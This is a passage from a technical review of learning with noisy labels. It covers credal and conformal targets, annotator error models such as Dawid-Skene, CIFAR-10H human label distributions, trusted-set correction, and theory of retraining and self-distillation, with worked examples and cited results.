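In the earlier group of a hundred cat photographs, eighty are labelled cat and twenty dog, and all must get the same prediction. With α = 0.05 and no added candidates, the labels pull the probability of cat towards 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. This exceeds the initial threshold of 0.75, so the method adds "cat" to the candidate sets of the twenty mislabelled photographs, which then stop influencing the network. The other eighty raise the probability of cat to 0.95, where their loss reaches zero, so the wrong labels do no lasting harm.

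If the network initially gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the same rule favours the wrong labels. "Dog" joins the candidate sets of the eighty correctly labelled photographs and cancels their influence, while the twenty wrong labels raise its probability to 0.95. Hard bootstrapping with a weight of 0.8 on the given label would have corrected this mistake, because the correct labels would have kept their influence. In RDA, only photographs outside the group could correct it, through the network's shared weights.

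A starting probability of 0.7 for dog would be harmless at first, because it is below 0.75 and all hundred labels still count. It would be locked in once the threshold dropped to 0.6. The schedule protects against early mistakes that training on the labels has time to correct, but not against mistakes that persist, such as those caused by misleading images and consistent human errors.

RDA also treats class overlap as label noise. For the earlier blurred photographs, four in five of which show cats, RDA moves the predicted probability of a cat from the correct 0.8 to 0.95, whereas hard bootstrapping moved it only to 0.84.

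*Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that keeps more of the given label's influence. In every epoch, it adds the network's top prediction as a candidate alongside the given label, however low the network's confidence, and counts how often each label has been a candidate. In one version, the target is each label's share of the counts. Training also lowers the predicted probability of every class except the given label and the current top prediction.

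The given label is a candidate in every epoch and starts with one extra count, so by the published formula its share of the target stays above one half. If a photograph is labelled dog and the network predicts cat ten times in a row, the target is 0.52 dog and 0.48 cat. On CIFAR-100N, the true label was often one of the two candidates. Adding more of the network's top predictions as candidates made disambiguation harder and lowered accuracy.

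### Conformal sets and held-out labels

Data the network has not trained on can show whether its confidence is justified. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) used credal sets as pseudo-labels for unlabelled images, but based their size on the network's own confidence. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier, 2022) replaced this rule with conformal prediction, which compares each new prediction with predictions on held-out labelled images.

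The method scores how strange a label looks, for example by taking the highest probability of any other class and subtracting the label's own. If the network predicts cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and frog 0.1, the score is −0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.6 for frog. The possibility of a label is then

π(k) = (number of held-out images whose true label scores at least as high + 1) / (number of held-out images + 1)

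Suppose that the true label scores at least −0.5 in 59 of 99 held-out images, but at least 0.5 in only 5. Cat gets a possibility of 0.60 and dog 0.06. Dividing both by the larger value gives 1 and 0.1. If the network were often confidently wrong, more true labels would have high scores. If 29 scored at least 0.5 instead of 5, dog's possibility would be 0.30 before rescaling and 0.5 after it, so the target would allow dog a much higher probability.

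If the held-out images are representative of new ones, the true label gets a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Lienen and colleagues argue that this guarantee limits self-confirmation where images of different classes lie close together. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, accuracy declined late in training under the older confidence-based rule but kept improving under the conformal version. The older rule finished at 52.54% and the conformal version at 54.13%, with deviations of nearly two points over three runs, so the trends during training are better evidence than the difference in final accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the conformal version was slightly worse, at 90.13% against 91.70%, because it had to hold out some of the labels.

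The guarantee is harder to obtain on a mislabelled dataset. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that sets calibrated on noisy labels are guaranteed to cover the noisy labels at the chosen rate, but not the true ones. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) adds that ignoring the noise leads to large sets, especially with many classes. If 20% of the labels in a 100-class dataset are random errors, sets that cover 90% of the given labels must include half of the wrong ones, which takes about 50 classes per set even with a nearly perfect classifier.

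Conformal filtering also leaves some errors in the targets. *ConformalSAM* (2025) uses a large pretrained model to label the pixels of unlabelled images and filters the results with conformal prediction. Because some labels are still wrong, a second stage discards them all and trains the network on its own predictions. This raised the score for overlap with the true regions by 3.1 to 4.4 points, so by then the network's own predictions were the better targets.

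### Optimistic and pessimistic targets

Credal targets are still in use. *SSP-RACL* (2024) applies RDA's rule to photographs of the retina and adjusts α for each class according to its error rate. The software library *probly* (2026) includes label relaxation among its calibration methods.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) addresses the optimism of the loss by training a network with two outputs, one on the most favourable distribution in the credal set and the other on the least favourable. The credal sets come from annotators or from another network's predictions, so the network being trained does not choose its own candidate labels.

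If 70% of annotators choose cat, the set contains every distribution that gives cat at least 0.7. When both outputs give cat the highest probability and frog the lowest, the optimistic target is cat 1.0 and the pessimistic target is cat 0.7 and frog 0.3. Training still pushes the optimistic output further towards the classes to which it already gives high probability. Wang and Chau's method uses cross-entropy, unlike RDA, so training continues to change a prediction even when it is inside the set. The method averages the two outputs for its final prediction and uses the distance between them as a measure of uncertainty.

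Wang and Chau trained this network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people, and tested it on other CIFAR-10 images. It matched the 87.0% accuracy of an ensemble of five networks and had a lower calibration error (2.9% versus 4.3%). On CIFAR-100, with labels taken from another network's softened predictions, it scored 77.2%, compared with 72.7% for the ensemble.

Wang and Chau proved a bound on the error of the averaged prediction, which loosens as the sets grow. The bound holds only if every set contains the true class probabilities, and they note that sets built from a limited number of annotators or an imperfect network may not. If 35 of 50 annotators choose cat but the true probability is 0.65, the set excludes the true probabilities.

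## Separating annotator error from real class overlap: CIFAR-10H and repeated labels

As the first section explained, careless annotators and class overlap can produce the same label counts. Suppose 70% of the labels for a large group of similar photographs are "cat" and 30% are "dog". The photographs may all show cats, with careless annotators getting 30% of the labels wrong, or 30% of the photographs may show dogs and every label may be correct.

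The share of "cat" labels is

P(label cat) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability that the animal is a cat, a is the probability that an annotator labels a cat "cat", and b is the probability that an annotator labels a dog "cat". This is one equation with three unknowns. The careless annotators correspond to p = 1 and a = 0.7, and the perfect ones to p = 0.7, a = 1 and b = 0. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a mixed explanation that fits equally well, with p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.233. Collecting more photographs of the same kind measures the 70% more precisely but doesn't favour any of the three.

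With more classes, even more combinations of true class probabilities and annotator error rates can produce the same label frequencies. In an example from *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023), three labels appear with frequencies of 25%, 45% and 30%. The true probability of the second class could be 0.59 or 0.70, and in both cases the annotators are right at least half of the time on every class. Choosing between such explanations requires an assumption about the errors, several labels per image, or some trusted labels.

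### Anchor points

The usual assumption is that error rates depend only on the true class and that some images certainly belong to each class. These images are called anchor points. If annotators write "cat" on 70% of the clear cats and 30% of the clear dogs, then a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, and the equation can be solved for p:

p = (share of "cat" labels − b) / (a − b)

A group of photographs with 70% "cat" labels then has p = 1. If the annotators always label clear animals correctly, the same group has p = 0.7. With more classes, the calculation multiplies the label probabilities by the inverse of the transition matrix, as *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains.

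Anchor points are hard to find without true labels. The standard method trains a network on the noisy labels, picks the image with the highest predicted probability of "cat", and treats its predicted probabilities as the error rates for cats. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that a poor prediction on a single image can ruin the estimate. For each class, their method instead selects the group of images with the highest share of that label, subject to a minimum size, and counts the labels in the group.

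De Juan and colleagues proved an error bound with two main terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of selected images, and the second grows with the share of those images that belong to other classes. A smaller group may therefore be purer but gives a less precise count.

If no images belong purely to one class, some bias in the estimated annotator error rate is unavoidable. Suppose that even the clearest photographs are cats with probability 0.9, and the annotators are perfect. A tenth of the labels in the group will be "dog", and the estimated error rate will be 10% even though the annotators made no errors.

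The assumption that error rates are the same for every image of a class is also doubtful, since people make more mistakes on confusing images. Wang and colleagues' 2021 method for instance-dependent noise therefore gives each image its own probability of being confusing. It assumes that labels on confusing images are unrelated to the true class and that all other labels are correct. The probability starts at 0.01, and as training raises it, the target moves from the given label towards the network's prediction. But with one label per image, the method has no direct evidence that an image is confusing. If the network confidently predicts the wrong class, the probability rises and the mistake becomes the target.

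### Why three labels can be enough

Repeated labels show how often annotators agree about the same image. If two careless annotators each independently mislabel 30% of clear cat photographs as dogs, they will disagree on 42% of those photographs. Annotators who always recognise the animal will never disagree, even if 30% of the animals are dogs.

Two labels per image are still not enough in general. The table compares two possible explanations for the same data.

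| Event | 50% cats, a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 80% cats, a = 0.75, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator writes "cat" | 60% | 60% |
| Two annotators both write "cat" | 45% | 45% |
| Three annotators all write "cat" | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Only the third label distinguishes them. Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three labels are both necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix for an image, under these conditions:

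- The annotators' answers are independent once the true class is fixed.
- All the labels have the same error rates.
- Every class has some probability of being the true one.
- The transition matrix has full rank, which means that no class's pattern of labels can be reproduced by combining the patterns of other classes.

An annotator who is right more than half of the time on every class satisfies the last condition. The result doesn't determine which class is which, so one must also assume that annotators are usually right. It also relies on the probabilities of different combinations of three labels, which three answers about one photograph don't reveal, so in practice many images have to share the same error rates.

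Nguyen, Do and Carneiro drop the full-rank condition and show that each image then needs 2C − 1 labels, where C is the number of classes. That is 19 labels for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand. Because collecting that many is impractical, their method takes extra labels from similar images.

Borrowing labels from similar images works if those images share a true class. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite earlier measurements of how often an image has the same class as its two nearest neighbours. The share was more than 99% with features from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% with features learned from noisy labels. The assumption fails where classes overlap, because two blurred photographs may look alike but show different animals. Their different labels would then look like annotator error.

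Even real repeated labels cannot always separate annotator error from class overlap. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to recognise the animal, and each person independently guesses "cat" with probability 0.7, the answers will look exactly like those of careless annotators labelling a clear cat. More labels on that photograph would not distinguish the two cases, but the same annotators' answers on clear photographs can show whether they are careless.

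### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the true answers are unknown. It gives each annotator a separate transition matrix and uses expectation-maximisation. The first class probabilities usually come from the annotators' votes. The method then repeats two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version, also uses:

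1. Estimate each annotator's matrix. The entry for true class k and label l is the share of class-k items that the annotator labelled l, with each item counted in proportion to its current probability of being in class k. The average of these probabilities gives the overall share of each class, π(k).
2. Update the class probabilities of each item. If the annotators gave the labels g₁, g₂ and g₃, the probability of class k is proportional to π(k) × T₁(k, g₁) × T₂(k, g₂) × T₃(k, g₃).

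The second step is the Bayes target with one factor for each annotator. As an example, suppose that annotators A, B and C label 100 photographs, and that "cat" and "dog" are equally common in every row of this table:

| Answers | Photographs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 64 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 16 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 16 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 4 |

If we treat the majority answer as correct, A is right on 96 photographs and B and C on 84 each. For a photograph that A labelled dog and the other two labelled cat, the product for cat is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.014, and for dog it is 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.012. Cat therefore gets a probability of 0.53, although two of the three annotators chose it.

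With these new probabilities, A's estimated accuracy rises to 96.5% and that of B and C falls to 82.0%. The probability of cat on the disputed photograph drops to 0.43, and after another round to 0.38. The estimates approach 100% for A and 80% for B and C, which would produce exactly the counts in the table, but they converge slowly, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". It corrects the majority's errors on the four photographs where A disagreed with B and C, without using any true labels.

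The result depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently. Suppose annotator A is always right, B is right 80% of the time, and C copies B. B and C then agree on every photograph and differ from A on 20% of them. The method therefore estimates an error rate of zero for B and C and 20% for A. Two annotators misled by the same confusing photographs would cause a milder version of this error.

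Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one true class, so it treats class overlap as error. Suppose that 50 annotators, each 80% accurate on both cats and dogs, label a blurred photograph, and 35 write "cat" and 15 write "dog". Each "cat" multiplies the odds of cat by four, and each "dog" divides them by four. The final odds of cat are 4²⁰ to 1, or more than a trillion to one, even though the correct probability of cat may be 0.7. The model also counts the 15 "dog" answers as mistakes, which lowers the estimated accuracy of the people who gave them.

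Later models add a difficulty level for each item but often keep the single true class. Chew and colleagues' model instead allows the true label to differ between annotators.

### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the annotators' labels, not the images. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) replaces the overall class share π(k) with a classifier's prediction for the individual item. The method combines this prediction with the annotators' labels, trains the classifier on the resulting probabilities, re-estimates the annotators' error rates and repeats. In the example above, if the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.9 on the disputed photograph, the first estimate for cat falls from 0.53 to 0.11.

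Using a classifier to judge labels and annotators is useful when each image has few labels, because the classifier can learn from many images at once. But it also reintroduces self-confirmation. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a kind of image, the method will count correct labels on those images as mistakes and underestimate the reliability of the annotators who gave them.

The classifier can represent overlap, for example by giving cat a probability of 0.7 for a blurred photograph. But the model assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the true class, so it treats annotators as equally accurate on blurred and clear photographs. As a result, 50 split answers would again produce a target close to certainty.

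### Human label distributions in CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, used the whole distribution of human answers as the target. They collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an average of 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants classified 200 images, with an obvious image after every 20 as an attention check. They excluded 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Unlike candidate sets, the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how many people chose each label.

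Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on these images, using either the original hard labels or the human distributions. Because the CIFAR-10 test images had become training data, they tested the networks on the 50,000 original training images and on several other collections. The hardest, ImageNet-Far, contains related but different objects, such as zebras in place of horses. The table gives averages over the networks. Cross-entropy is measured against the official labels, and lower is better.

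| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human distributions | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on human distributions improved accuracy slightly and the networks' probabilities much more. The networks were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This is what better calibration should look like, although it doesn't measure calibration error directly. Peterson and colleagues also found these networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it.

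Another experiment tested whether any soft target would have done as well. The networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, then on the CIFAR-10H images with different targets. The table shows the cross-entropy between their predictions and the human distributions for three of the networks.

| Targets | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
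| Hard labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| One human distribution per class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Each image's human distribution | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Hard labels sampled from the human distributions | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Mixup and class-level distributions helped, but the distribution for the individual image helped more. Hard labels sampled from that distribution worked equally well, because the average of many sampled targets is the distribution itself. A "dog" label on a blurred cat can therefore be useful training data, and a relabelling method that corrects it to "cat" removes information. When tested against the official labels, models trained on the human distributions had a slightly higher cross-entropy than those trained on hard labels (0.17 against 0.14 for DenseNet), so a benchmark with one answer per image can fail to show the benefit.

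CIFAR-10H does not separate error from overlap either. Participants had to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, so some answers must be slips, and training treats those as real uncertainty. Rare slips barely change the label distributions. If people misclick on 2% of clear cat and dog images, the anchor-point formula corrects an observed cat share of 70% to 71%. Sampling error matters more, since a 70% share of 51 answers has a standard error of about six percentage points.

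### How sharpening and entropy terms remove this information

Several of the methods described earlier would erase these distributions. DivideMix's sharpening raises a target of 0.7 for cat to 0.84, and a second sharpening raises it to 0.97.

Neither step changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same, but the expected cross-entropy rises. If 70% of such photographs show cats, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.68 for a prediction of 0.84 and 1.05 for 0.97, mostly because of the 30% that show dogs.

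An entropy term has a similar effect even if the target never moves. Suppose the target stays at the human distribution, cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, and the loss includes the entropy of the prediction with a weight of 0.8, as in joint optimisation. At the minimum, the pull towards the target balances the push towards certainty:

p − 0.7 = 0.8 × p (1 − p) log [p / (1 − p)]

The solution is p = 0.87. The network ends up overconfident although every target is correct.

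### Correction with a small trusted set

Trusted labels can provide the evidence that noisy labels lack. The simplest use is to estimate the transition matrix. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) introduces FasTEN, which trains part of a network to predict the noisy labels. Averaging those predictions over the trusted images of cats gives the error rates for cats. The matrix is the same for every image of a class, so it can't describe errors that depend on the image.

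*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the matrix with a small correction network that takes a noisy label and the image's internal features and outputs a corrected label. Training this network requires images with both a noisy and a true label, but the trusted images have only true ones. The method therefore adds a second output to the classifier, trains it to predict noisy labels, and uses its predictions as simulated noisy labels for the trusted images.

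On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the classifier trains for 40 epochs before the first correction. Every five epochs after that, the method trains a new correction network on 80% of the trusted images and applies it to the noisy dataset. The new target is a weighted average of the original label and all the corrections so far. In the "closed loop" of the title, the method chooses the weights that work best on the other 20% of the trusted images, so a bad correction should receive little weight.

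Lin and colleagues proved that the best weighted average is at least as good as the original label and each individual correction, because the average could always give all the weight to the best of them. The proof assumes ideal weights, but on CIFAR the real ones come from at most 1,000 images with simulated noisy labels.

The table shows accuracy at the end of training. Except in the last row, the trusted set has 5,000 images, a tenth of the original training set. L2B is a form of bootstrapping that uses the trusted images to learn how much weight to give the label and the prediction.

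| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | FasTEN | L2B | Closed-loop correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 79.92% | 88.82% | 90.51% | 92.61% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | 54.54% | 81.16% | 85.79% | 91.09% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 60% | 39.72% | 61.88% | 74.23% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 40% | 40.09% | 45.79% | 59.55% | 63.58% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 40%, 1,000 trusted images | 41.41% | 43.07% | 58.79% | 55.43% |

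At its best epoch, FasTEN matched closed-loop correction on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise (92.68% against 92.65%), where a single matrix describes the errors correctly, but it fell well behind on instance-dependent noise. With only 1,000 trusted images, L2B did better than closed-loop correction at a 40% noise rate and slightly worse at 60%.

The weighted average mattered most when trusted labels were scarce. With 1,000 trusted images and 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, using only the latest correction lowered accuracy from 43.50% to 21.54%. With 5,000 trusted images, accuracy fell only from 50.74% to 47.12%.

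On Clothing1M, closed-loop correction reached 80.23% with all the available trusted labels and 78.17% with a tenth of them, compared with 69.21% for ordinary training. Fan and Li's TRACE had reached 77.6% without trusted labels, though in a different set-up. The main expense of closed-loop correction is the trusted labels, since it adds little computing time. Training on Clothing1M took 0.55 hours per epoch on one graphics card, about eight hours in total, while L2B needed 3.47 hours per epoch. On CIFAR, the whole run took 21 minutes, of which just over one minute was spent on anything other than training the classifier.

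### Estimating the errors without trusted labels

Held-out noisy labels can sometimes replace trusted ones. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) correct labels by checking whether training on the corrected labels makes a classifier better at predicting other noisy labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will agree with only 80% of them, but under suitable conditions no other classifier will agree with more. Their method raised label accuracy to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

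The proof holds only if the correct label is the most common one within each class and a perfect classifier exists, which rules out class overlap. In the first section's example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.55, one-sided mistakes made "dog" the most common label. On held-out labels with the same errors, a classifier that predicts dog would score higher than one that predicts cat.

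CANOLA (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*) estimates a transition matrix from images it selects itself. One network trains on the whole dataset and another on a growing subset of apparently clean images. At first, an image joins the subset if the first network predicts its given label. Later, both networks have to predict it. The method then estimates the matrix by counting how often each class receives each label, using the second network's predictions in place of the true classes.

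CANOLA next trains the second network with this matrix, much as in forward correction. Once the loss levels off, it blends the network's predictions into the labels. The whole cycle repeats for about ten rounds. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the best weight for the prediction was 0.8. With that weight, the original label counts for only 4% of the updated label after two rounds, so this soft update is close to joint optimisation, which discards the given labels.

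Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA on Clothing1M and on labels from language models and other automatic labellers. It reduced the share of wrong labels in all 18 tests. The table also gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally, for a classifier trained on the original labels and for one trained on the corrected labels.

| Dataset and source of labels | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | F1 before | F1 after |
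|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics), automatic rules | 44.1% | 16.4% | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| RESISC45, vision-language model | 35.9% | 21.2% | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| Clothing1M, sellers' keywords | 38.3% | 28.5% | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| OrganAMNIST (medical scans), semi-supervised labeller | 27.6% | 21.5% | 80.4 | 75.1 |

In the last row, the labels improved but the classifier got worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it matters which labels a method corrects, as well as how many. Hard updates, which replace each label with the network's top class, left 28.7% of the RESISC45 labels wrong, compared with 21.2% for soft updates. The average run took about 14 minutes on two older graphics cards. A simpler method that compares each label with those of similar images took about one minute but usually left more errors.

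The transition matrix does not provide independent evidence, because if both networks have learned the same regular mistake, the matrix records it as correct labelling. CANOLA's outside evidence comes mainly from the pretrained models that supply its features. On RESISC45, the share of wrong labels fell to 21.2% with features from CLIP, but was 33.4% with features from ResNet-50, an older image network.

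Good features don't help when the image lacks the necessary detail. One aerial photograph in RESISC45 shows a railway station with a large red roof and barely visible tracks. The vision-language model had labelled it a stadium. CANOLA kept that label, and three of the other correction methods changed it to "airport".

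## Mathematical models of when retraining on predictions helps

A network that retrains on its own predictions receives no new labels, so any improvement must come from using its existing labels better. Experiments with deep networks rarely isolate this effect. Three analyses isolate it in models simple enough to solve. These models apply a linear classifier to fixed features, which are numbers that describe each image and do not change during training.

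### Two separable classes with flipped labels

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, study two classes, +1 and −1. Each given label ŷ differs from the true label y with probability f, which is below one half and the same for every example. The features are

x = y (1 + u) μ + z

Here μ is a fixed vector, u is a random positive number and z is a random vector at right angles to μ. Every input therefore lies on the correct side of a boundary, at least the length of μ away from it. This minimum distance, the margin, measures how well separated the classes are.

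The first classifier is the average of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its given label:

w = (1/n) Σ ŷ(i) x(i)

The classifier assigns a new input x to the class given by the sign of x · w. This amounts to a weighted vote among the training labels, where each label's weight depends on how similar its example is to x. To retrain, Das and colleagues replace every given label with the classifier's hard prediction and recompute the average.

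In the first average, correct labels add to the component along μ and wrong ones subtract from it. With f = 0.4, the net signal is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its full strength. If the resulting classifier predicts the true label for 89% of the training examples, and its errors were random, the signal in the second average would be 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, almost four times as strong. The signal is stronger still because the errors are concentrated near the boundary, where examples contribute least to it.

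Retraining on predictions also has a drawback, because the predictions depend on the whole training set and so carry accidental patterns in the first classifier over into the new labels. This dependence made the proof difficult, so Das and colleagues constructed substitute labels that depend much less on the other examples and showed that these almost always match the real predictions.

They compared a lower bound on the first classifier's error with an upper bound on the retrained classifier's error. Both bounds contain a term that shrinks exponentially as n/d grows, where d is the number of features. The rate of decay is proportional to (1 − 2f)² for the first classifier and approximately to 1 − 2f for the retrained one. At f = 0.45, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so retraining can help most when the labels are close to random.

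For a fixed margin, and f close enough to one half, the proof guarantees an improvement when n lies roughly in the range

N log N to d × N, where N = d / (1 − 2f)²

Below the range, the first classifier may be no more accurate than the labels it would replace. Das and colleagues showed that any method needs a number of examples proportional to N to learn reliably from such labels. The upper end of the range may only reflect the method of proof. The range omits constant factors, so it describes how the required number of examples grows but doesn't give an actual sample size.

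Das and colleagues illustrate the role of separation using 300 examples, 50 features and f = 0.4. With a squared margin of 0.5, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With a squared margin of 0.3, accuracy stayed at 68%, even though the classifier was already more accurate than its labels, 60% of which were correct. They give no averages over repeated draws, so chance may account for some of the difference. The difference is consistent with the theorem, in which a larger margin lowers the number of examples needed.

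### Retraining only where label and prediction agree

Full retraining ignores the given labels once the first classifier is trained. Das and colleagues also tested consensus-based retraining, which keeps only the examples whose given label matches that classifier's prediction.

They applied retraining to label privacy, where the noise is deliberate. Label differential privacy requires that changing one person's label changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. In the simplest scheme, each label stays correct with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and ε = 3, that is 17%. Retraining uses only the noisy labels and predictions made from them, so it causes no further loss of privacy.

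The table gives results for a refined version of this scheme, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR images. The first three numeric columns are test accuracies.

| Dataset and ε | First network | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained where label and prediction agree | Given labels correct | Agreed labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 57.78% | 60.07% | 63.84% | 32.61% | 76.17% |
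| CIFAR-100, ε = 3 | 23.53% | 24.42% | 29.98% | 22.35% | 76.09% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 5 | 55.75% | 56.98% | 59.47% | 68.09% | 94.83% |

On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, accuracy rose by 6.4 points, although the selection kept only 11% of the images. Retraining on this smaller set, which had far better labels, worked better than retraining on the full set. On AG News, which has four news topics, accuracy at ε = 0.5 rose from 69.21% to 75.63% with full retraining and to 80.95% with retraining on the agreed labels.

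When there are many classes, agreement between a label and a prediction is strong evidence that both are correct, because two independent mistakes would seldom fall on the same wrong class. At ε = 3, the predictions were right on 24.90% of the training images. If labels and predictions erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other 99 classes, about 90% of the labels that matched the predictions would be correct. Only 76% were, which suggests that the network had memorised some wrong labels, or that labels and predictions favoured the same wrong classes.

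The last row of the table does not fit the simple explanation for full retraining. At ε = 5, the predictions on the training set were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.51% against 68.09%), but replacing the labels with them still raised test accuracy by 1.2 points. Unlike random flips, a network's errors follow patterns in the images, so they affect the next network differently.

Retraining on agreed labels also helped networks that had memorised more. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 4, a 34-layer network reached only 37.53%, compared with 44.53% for the 18-layer one, and retraining on agreed labels raised it to 43.87%. When the first round of training used forward correction, this retraining raised accuracy from 41.80% to 46.53%. These experiments relied on 5,000 images with clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop. The theorem covers only full retraining, so there is no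 proof for retraining on agreed labels, which was more successful.

### Self-distillation as averaging

Self-distillation trains a new copy of a model on the soft predictions of the previous copy, the teacher, and can repeat this for many rounds. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derived a formula for the result of self-distillation with any number of classes.

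Jeong and Chung assumed that two images of the same class have similarity c, measured by the inner product of their features, and that images of different classes have a lower similarity c′. Every class has n images and appears n times among the given labels. The classifier is a softmax layer with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. To make the equations solvable, they replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, which is accurate when the logits are small.

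After t rounds, counting the first model as round one, the prediction for a training image is a mixture of three ingredients:

- the image's own given label, with weight aᵗ
- the average given label of all images in its true class, with weight bᵗ − aᵗ
- equal probability for every class, with weight 1 − bᵗ

If S stands for K²nλ, the constants are

a = (1 − c) / (S + 1 − c)

b = [1 − c + n(c − c′)] / [S + 1 − c + n(c − c′)]

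Both lie between 0 and 1. The weight penalty reduces both, but b is larger because n similar images contribute to it. Training never uses the true classes. The model averages over them only because images of the same class have similar features.

These constants are eigenvalues. If we subtract 1/K from every label probability, each round multiplies the table of labels by the same matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A pattern that varies among images of one class has the eigenvalue a, while a pattern that differs only between classes has the eigenvalue b. After t rounds, these patterns have been scaled by aᵗ and bᵗ, so individual label errors fade before the differences between classes do. A third eigenvalue, larger than both, belongs to the pattern that is identical for all images and therefore carries no information about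 class.

Suppose that a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, and that there are two classes, cats and dogs, each with 60% of its labels correct. The formula gives these probabilities of "cat" for photographs of cats:

| Round | Photograph labelled dog | Photograph labelled cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In round two, the weight on the photograph's own label is 0.25, which is still enough to outweigh the slight majority among similar photographs. By round four, that weight is 0.06, and the model corrects the label. By round 50, bᵗ has fallen to 0.005, and the predictions for cats and dogs are almost identical. In exact arithmetic, "cat" always stays ahead, but by a shrinking amount. Further rounds do harm when small irregularities in real data, such as unequal classes, outweigh the remaining difference.

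Jeong and Chung proved that the model classifies every image correctly after t rounds if, within each true class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of each wrong label by more than 1 / [(b/a)ᵗ − 1]. In the example, this difference is 0.2, so four rounds are needed. If 80% of the labels were correct, two would be enough.

The theorem treats the training set as the entire population, so it is about correcting existing labels. A new photograph has no given label to outweigh, so under the same assumptions even the first model would classify it correctly whenever the true class is the most common label among similar images. Any gain in accuracy on new images must therefore come from differences between real features and what the theorem assumes about them.

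Other analyses differ on how many rounds are useful. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) found that several rounds can be much better than one in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) studied two overlapping classes with noisy labels and recommended stopping early. They attributed most of the improvement to hard pseudo-labels, which remove label noise, and found the largest gains on moderately sized datasets.

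### Keeping the teacher's top two classes

When few labels are correct, the correct label has only a small lead over each wrong one, and repeated averaging needs many rounds. If there are ten classes, 12% of labels are correct and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong label has a 9.8% share. The correct label then leads by 2.2 points, and the model needs seven rounds with the same a and b.

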